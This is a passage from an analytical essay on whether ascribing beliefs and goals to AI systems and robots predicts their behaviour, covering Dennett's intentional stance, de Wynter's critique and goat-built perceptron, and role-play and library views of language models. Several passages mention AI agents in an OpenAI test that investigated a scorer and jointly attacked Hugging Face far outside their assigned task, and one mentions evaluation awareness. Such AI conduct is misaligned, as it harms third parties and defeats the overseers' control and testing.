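The explanations had little effect on how well people thought they understood the systems. Of the 23 who answered the question twice, four reported better understanding afterwards, six reported worse and 13 reported no change. Nine became more confident in their decisions, and this did not depend on whether they felt they understood more.

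These self-reports are poor evidence of what people had learned. One job-seeker said talking about the system had made her realise she didn't understand it, which may have been progress. Another participant based a high rating on having watched television programmes about AI. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict a score or detect a mistake. It was also about whether to adopt a system, and people who had just received a bad score might ask different questions.

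### When people treat robots as agents

Both studies show that people readily talk about aims when they discuss machines. Experiments with robots test more directly when people ascribe mental states to the machine itself. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. For each story, participants set a slider between 0, for a completely mechanical explanation (such as calibration), and 100, for a completely mental one (such as curiosity).

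The average was 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end. Averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot was the same in all of them. Averages also differed between people. Of the 89 who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot, based on an average score significantly above zero. This test is very easy to pass, since almost any use of the mental explanations would raise the average above zero. The variation between stories is better evidence, but participants still had to choose between two sentences the researchers had written. Judging one of them more plausible is different from using it to predict what the robot will do next.

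The study also had no human comparison. The researchers tried to make one, but people found it strange to read about a person calibrating motors. An earlier study they describe compared a person with a humanoid robot. Its participants explained the behaviour of both in similar mental terms but felt less confident about the robot.

According to *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, people in an experiment were more inclined to take the intentional stance towards the robot iCub after it had behaved in a humanlike way, but not after it had behaved like a machine. Researchers first ran the experiment in Italy and then repeated it in Singapore.

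Brain studies suggest that people do not treat machines entirely as they treat one another. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes an imaging study in which areas involved in thinking about other minds responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports a similar split for language, in which people may consciously treat an AI system's words as intentional while their brains still register that the words came from a machine. These results describe the observer's response and don't show whether the intentional stance would have predicted the machine's behaviour well.

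Actions can show what a person expects more clearly than a slider can. *Helping or watching it happen* describes a game in which people and a robot, Epi, took turns placing balls on a grid. On one turn, Epi failed to pick up its ball and reached towards a space with an empty hand. From the design stance, this was a malfunction. The other player waited briefly, then put her own ball where it would have stopped Epi from winning if Epi's move had succeeded. She seems to have responded to the move Epi was trying to make, although Epi had not placed a ball on that turn.

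## When does talk of beliefs and goals mislead?

The player who blocked Epi's unfinished move treated the robot as an agent, which was a sensible way to play. Researchers do much the same when they write that a program understands a question or pursues a goal. Critics object that researchers who use such words often assume what they were supposed to show, and lead people to expect a system to do things it won't.

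### Names that beg the question

In 1976, when AI researchers wrote their programs by hand and chose a name for each part, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to some of those names. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his warning that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics and advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

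Suppose a program reads "Anna put the ball in the box" and correctly answers the question "Where is the ball?" If the programmer has named its main loop UNDERSTAND, people will expect the program to know that the box isn't empty. If the loop is named G0034, they will have to test the program to find out. The program does the same thing in both cases, so the name was their only reason to expect this.

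McDermott was writing about the names of parts, whereas Dennett's stance ascribes beliefs to a whole system because of how it behaves. But a word such as "wants" also creates expectations that an observer has to check. Saying that the CoinRun agent wanted to go right implied that it would get past obstacles on the way, and it did. The term "evaluation awareness" implied that a model would notice a test without being asked, which the experiment had not shown.

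*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* found that wishful mnemonics were still common 45 years later. IBM, for example, claimed on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, though a system may score highly by taking a shortcut.

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues examined a year of abstracts from ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and news articles from the same period. They found some description of AI in human terms in 74 per cent of the abstracts and 88 per cent of the articles. These figures measure wording, not error, since researchers can write that a model believes something and then test the claim carefully.

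### De Wynter's survey

Adrian de Wynter makes a more serious accusation in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026). He argues that research on the human-like traits of language models often assumes its conclusions. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* describes his survey of 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, which he collected from two online databases and filtered with the language model GPT-5.2. He found that 57 per cent of the papers assumed that language models have human-like traits, and 36 per cent concluded that they do. Of the 47 papers specifically about such traits, 77 per cent, or about 36, concluded that the models have them.

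De Wynter argues that if researchers assume a model has a trait such as fear and then find it, their reasoning is circular, and that if they don't find it, they can't tell whether the assumption was wrong or the experiment was faulty.

The first part depends on what counts as an assumption. In de Wynter's view, even a paper that tries to disprove that a model can explain itself assumes there is a self to explain. This is too strict. A doctor who tests a patient for diabetes doesn't assume that the patient has it, only that the disease is defined well enough for a test to detect it. De Wynter has a stronger case when he asks for explicit measurement criteria, because many papers on understanding or morality may lack a measure as well defined as blood sugar is for diabetes.

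The survey doesn't show that the assumptions produced the conclusions. About 11 of the 47 papers did not conclude in favour of human-like traits, so such studies don't always favour them. To show that the assumptions had this effect, one would have to compare papers that made them with papers that studied the same questions without them.

The second part of the argument applies to every science. If a new telescope doesn't show a planet, the planet may not be there or the telescope may be broken, so astronomers first point it at a planet they know. Researchers who study belief have fewer agreed cases to check their methods on, but they can still do some checking. Smolin and Wilder built a degree of belief into their equation, and the answers of weaker models still fitted it badly.

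De Wynter recommends a "null assumption", which means reporting that a model produces a certain output under certain conditions, without treating this as evidence for or against a human-like trait. He also adapts Morgan's canon, a rule from nineteenth-century animal research, to say that nobody should explain a machine's behaviour by higher cognitive processes when a simpler explanation works.

Smolin and Wilder's main results would hold under the null assumption. In their equation, the degree of belief is z, a name as neutral as G0034, and z predicts the same answers whatever anyone calls it. But neutral reports, though good for stating results, are a poor source of new predictions. Smolin and Wilder used the idea of belief to decide what to test. Nobody would expect a number inferred from questions about the chance of kidney disease to predict bets on the disease unless they thought of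 the number as something like a belief.

### A neural network made of goats

To illustrate his argument, de Wynter built a small neural network in the map editor of *Age of Empires II*, a strategy game. His project page, *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, explains how it works. A goat standing on grass represents 0 and a goat on a bridge represents 1. When the input goats reach a gate, the game removes them and places a new goat on the path for the correct output. Other goats, on strips of ice, signal when a gate is ready, to keep the calculations in order.

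The network has two inputs, each with a weight, and the inputs and weights are all 0 or 1. For each input, a gate checks whether the input matches its weight, and the network outputs 1 only if both match. If both weights are 1, the network computes the logical function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Training has to find this setting of the weights among the four possible ones. De Wynter designed a training circuit that compares the output with the correct answer and changes the weights. It worked when he tested it in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, but he had not finished scripting it in the game when he wrote the page.

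De Wynter also proves that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation. In principle, somebody could rebuild a language model from goats, LEGO, or the residents of Greater Boston texting each other the steps. The rebuilt model would give the same answers, but few people would say that Boston felt empathy because its residents were doing the arithmetic. De Wynter concludes that how human a system seems depends on how it is presented, for example with fast replies in a familiar chat window.

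This is a good argument against relying on impressions, such as ascribing beliefs to a chatbot only because it writes smoothly. However, the intentional stance is a way of predicting outputs from inputs, and de Wynter keeps both the same. Anyone who could predict a chatbot's answers by ascribing beliefs to it could predict the goat version's answers in the same way, once somebody had translated the goats into words. The prediction would fail only where speed matters, because the goat version would be far slower.

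The example shows that one can redescribe any computation at a low level, in terms of logic gates or goats. The same is true of Dennett's chess computer and his stockbroker, and it doesn't make higher-level descriptions false. A reader of *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a blog post about de Wynter's paper, drew the opposite conclusion about consciousness, that if a program is conscious in a data centre, it is also conscious on any other machine.

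We don't need to attribute beliefs to the network that de Wynter actually built, because a description of its gates predicts everything it does. IBM (2026) points out in a newsletter article that one could call the goats "agentic" and say that they cooperate. These words add nothing to the circuit diagram, for the same reason that talk of beliefs adds nothing to an explanation of an alarm clock. The same would be true if the gates were made of silicon.

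### Counterfeit people

Dennett himself came to fear that people would treat AI systems as persons. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), published in The Atlantic, he warned that artificial people could destroy civilisation. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people would distract and confuse citizens and exploit their fears until they accepted their own subjugation. According to the essay's subtitle, the companies that make counterfeit people are committing vandalism and should be held liable. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist and notes that it is scathing about the AI community, where Dennett had many admirers.

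Dennett could grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs and still object when people ascribe beliefs to chatbots, because he never held that every intentional system is a person. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby note that he recommended a separate "personal stance" for treating a system as an ethical being. For example, an opponent can predict a chess computer's moves from its beliefs and goals without trusting it or owing it anything.

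The intentional stance also helps to explain how counterfeit care could mislead people. An observer ascribes the desires that a system ought to have, and we usually infer that someone who listens patiently to our troubles cares about us. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep conversations going as long as possible. A user who thinks it cares about her will expect it to suggest that she go to bed, but it asks another question. She ascribed the wrong desire, based on evidence the company had given her. If she had ascribed a desire to prolong the conversation, she could have used the same stance to predict the chatbot's behavior correctly.

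This makes deception by design a real danger for anyone who uses the intentional stance, but it doesn't establish Dennett's larger claim that civilisation could end. That claim is a forecast, and it depends on how many people the counterfeits would mislead and how much power this would give their owners.

### Who is harmed?

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) sort twenty-one concerns about treating AI systems as human-like into five groups: people's knowledge, their emotions, their control over their own decisions, their moral judgements, and society and its institutions. They describe their review as narrative and conceptual, so the number shows how many kinds of harm people worry about, not how often those harms occur.

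Freire and colleagues think part of the problem is that people act on AI systems' suggestions and judge them as they would a human's. Someone who has spent an hour explaining a problem to a human adviser can usually expect better advice at the end than at the beginning. But they cite evidence that the accuracy of language models can decline over long conversations, so a user who expects the same of a chatbot may trust it most when it is least reliable.

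Some reported harms are much more serious. The Decoder lists emotional attachment and reinforced delusions among the risks de Wynter identifies, and notes that people have linked suicides to chatbot conversations in isolated cases. Such a link doesn't show how much the person's belief that the chatbot had a mind contributed to the death, compared with what the chatbot wrote.

Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it linguistic pareidolia. The impression can persist even in people who know they are talking to a machine, which suggests that labelling chatbots as artificial would not be enough to remove it. One theory they discuss is that evolution made people too ready to detect agents, because mistaking a bush for a predator was much less dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a predator for a bush. Seeing an agent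 where there is none may not be the safer mistake when a product is designed to seem friendly.

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA led users to think that it understood them. According to the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues rightly reply that its persistence doesn't make it accurate, since better performance might only strengthen the illusion. The relevant difference between the two systems is how well the ascribed beliefs predict what they write. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a person who talked to ELIZA for an hour might well credit it with beliefs and still be wrong, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its replies better, including its mistakes.

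Developers can also train a system to use words that make it seem to have beliefs. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said it trained its chatbot Claude to use phrases such as "I believe". Such phrases are then weak evidence that Claude believes anything, although its other behaviour may still provide some evidence.

### Chatbots as role-players

In 2023, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we keep talking about the beliefs and desires of AI systems, but treat this as describing a role they play. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) illustrates the idea with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, believed was sentient. On the role-play account, we can say that LaMDA is in pain if we mean that it is in pain within the fiction, just as we might say that Hamlet is angry.

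The role-play account predicts some behaviour better than ascribing ordinary beliefs does. An observer who thought Gemini was only playing the secret service agent would have expected it to drop the role when told it could, and it nearly always did.

Role-play predicts Gemini's behavior less well in the conversations where a system prompt had told it that it was Qwen, because it did not stop identifying as Qwen as easily. We could explain this as playing the role more stubbornly only after seeing the result.

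The phrase "within the fiction" also fits conversations better than actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been playing the part of hackers, but the attack was real. Somebody who knew which part an agent was playing would still need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the character to predict its next step. Role-play therefore mainly changes who or what holds the beliefs, and prediction still relies mostly on the intentional stance.

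Dennett held that the patterns we describe when we ascribe beliefs are there whether or not anyone notices them, so it would be a mistake to equate the intentional stance with make-believe. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) found two studies, one of them by Shanahan, that draw on Dennett and treat ascribed beliefs as a "useful fiction", a less realist view than Dennett's own.

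### Language models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues regard language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have found out. They don't regard the models as agents, even fictional ones. Henry Farrell, who has written with Gopnik, describes the view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* People, especially children, discover how the world works by experimenting on it. Language models have contact only with the text that people produce, so they should be good at summarising, organising and combining existing knowledge, but poor at discovering new causes and effects. They may also distort what they transmit.

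This view explains better than the intentional stance does why the chatbot repeated a myth about brains. A rational agent that wanted to be right and had read both the myth and the corrections should have preferred the corrections, whereas a technology for transmitting culture can be expected to transmit popular errors too. The prediction about new causes is less secure for AI agents, because an agent that runs code and receives the results gets information from outside its training text. The view also gives no reason to expect agents to spend days investigating a scorer, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, since a library doesn't look for anything.

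Farrell compares four perspectives on language models and asks which questions each is useful for, without claiming that this one is the only correct way to think about them. Someone who wants to know how chatbots will change education may well learn more from the history of printing than from a list of a chatbot's beliefs. That doesn't justify inferring that models have no access to meaning because they only predict text or lack a body. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this inference the mirror image of the error of treating models as human, and it has the same weakness as calling a model "just a text predictor".

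### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald examine what they call bibliotechnism, a stricter version of the library view. It holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, the text they produce can have meaning only because people's text does, just as a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did.

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism can account for these. They imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another at random. "Plato was born in 1564" is false and possibly new, but it has a meaning because the program copied the name from one human text and the structure from another. If the wind happened to blow sand into the shape of the same sentence, it would mean nothing. Language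 models resemble the program because they write intelligible text as a result of training on intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if developers had trained them on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody in that text had used it for him. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before.

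A defender of bibliotechnism has to find some person whose intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **People who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- **The model's creators.** A thermometer can display a temperature nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model to chat and another built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
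- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day, people could learn the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

They consider the last reply the most promising and don't claim to have ruled it out. They themselves suggest that interpretationism solves the problem, because on that view the model may have intended the name to refer to Robespierre.

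The defender could also answer that the name stands for whoever fits the description, and that the words in the description get their meaning from human text. This seems reasonable for Starlight, but something must still connect the name with the description, and ordinarily a speaker's intention does that.

The dispute is about what the name means, so it doesn't yet give a reason to prefer either view for predicting behaviour. A different experiment might give one. Researchers could stop the model after its first clue, that Starlight was born in the 18th century, and then, in many separate copies of the conversation, ask it who Starlight is. The model should name Robespierre in nearly all of them if it had already settled on him, and various people from the period if it was only keeping its text consistent. The first result would support ascribing the intention to the model, provided that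 Robespierre isn't just its usual answer to such a request.

### Do machines need a stance of their own?

Strasser and Wilby propose an "AI-stance", between the design and intentional stances, for machines that take part in social interactions. They think people who take the intentional stance attribute too much to such machines, including moral responsibility, which makes little sense for a computer that breaks down mid-task. They also think the design stance leaves too much out, because a machine can act rationally within its own domain. Someone who takes the AI-stance attributes minimal agency to the machine within the domain it was designed for, and a different share of the responsibility to its human partner.

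If a kitchen robot is helping someone make a sauce, an observer who takes the AI-stance will expect it to fetch another whisk when the first one breaks, but not to react when the cook cuts himself. Someone who ascribed an ordinary desire to help would also expect it to react to the cut, and would be wrong. But the AI-stance would have poorly predicted the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they planned and cooperated far outside the task OpenAI had given them. It is also hard to say where the task ends for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to law.

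The moral argument for a new stance is weaker still. As Strasser and Wilby acknowledge, Dennett did not think that taking the intentional stance towards something makes it a moral agent. Veit and Browning (2023) think the existing stances are enough to explain how people react to social robots, which they regard as interactive depictions. In their view, the design stance explains why people treat the robots as manufactured objects, and the intentional stance explains why people still interact with them as if they were agents.

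*Making the “stance” explicit* suggests separating beliefs from goals within the intentional stance, because its author finds it very useful to ascribe beliefs to base models but not very useful to ascribe goals to them. This is only one user's experience, but the distinction would explain some behaviour that puzzles people who are used to chatbots. If a user types a question, a base model may continue with four more questions, as if completing an exam paper. An observer who thought the model wanted to help would expect an answer. Ascribing only beliefs avoids that mistake, and still lets the observer expect the model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

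Something still has to replace the missing goal. For a base model, its function of continuing text can do so, which makes the prediction half intentional and half design-stance. Using a function this way works less well for an agent such as GPT-OSS-20B moving on a grid, because an observer who left out the goal square could hardly have predicted which way it would move.

The same post suggests that some behaviour may need a fourth stance. Its example is the shifting shapes of a large flock of starlings, which none of Dennett's three stances explains particularly well. The behaviour of AI systems can also be hard to predict by considering one agent at a time. An observer might have correctly ascribed a desire to pass to each agent in OpenAI's test and still not have foreseen that hundreds of them would join one attack. But the post doesn't specify how an observer would make predictions from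 the fourth stance.
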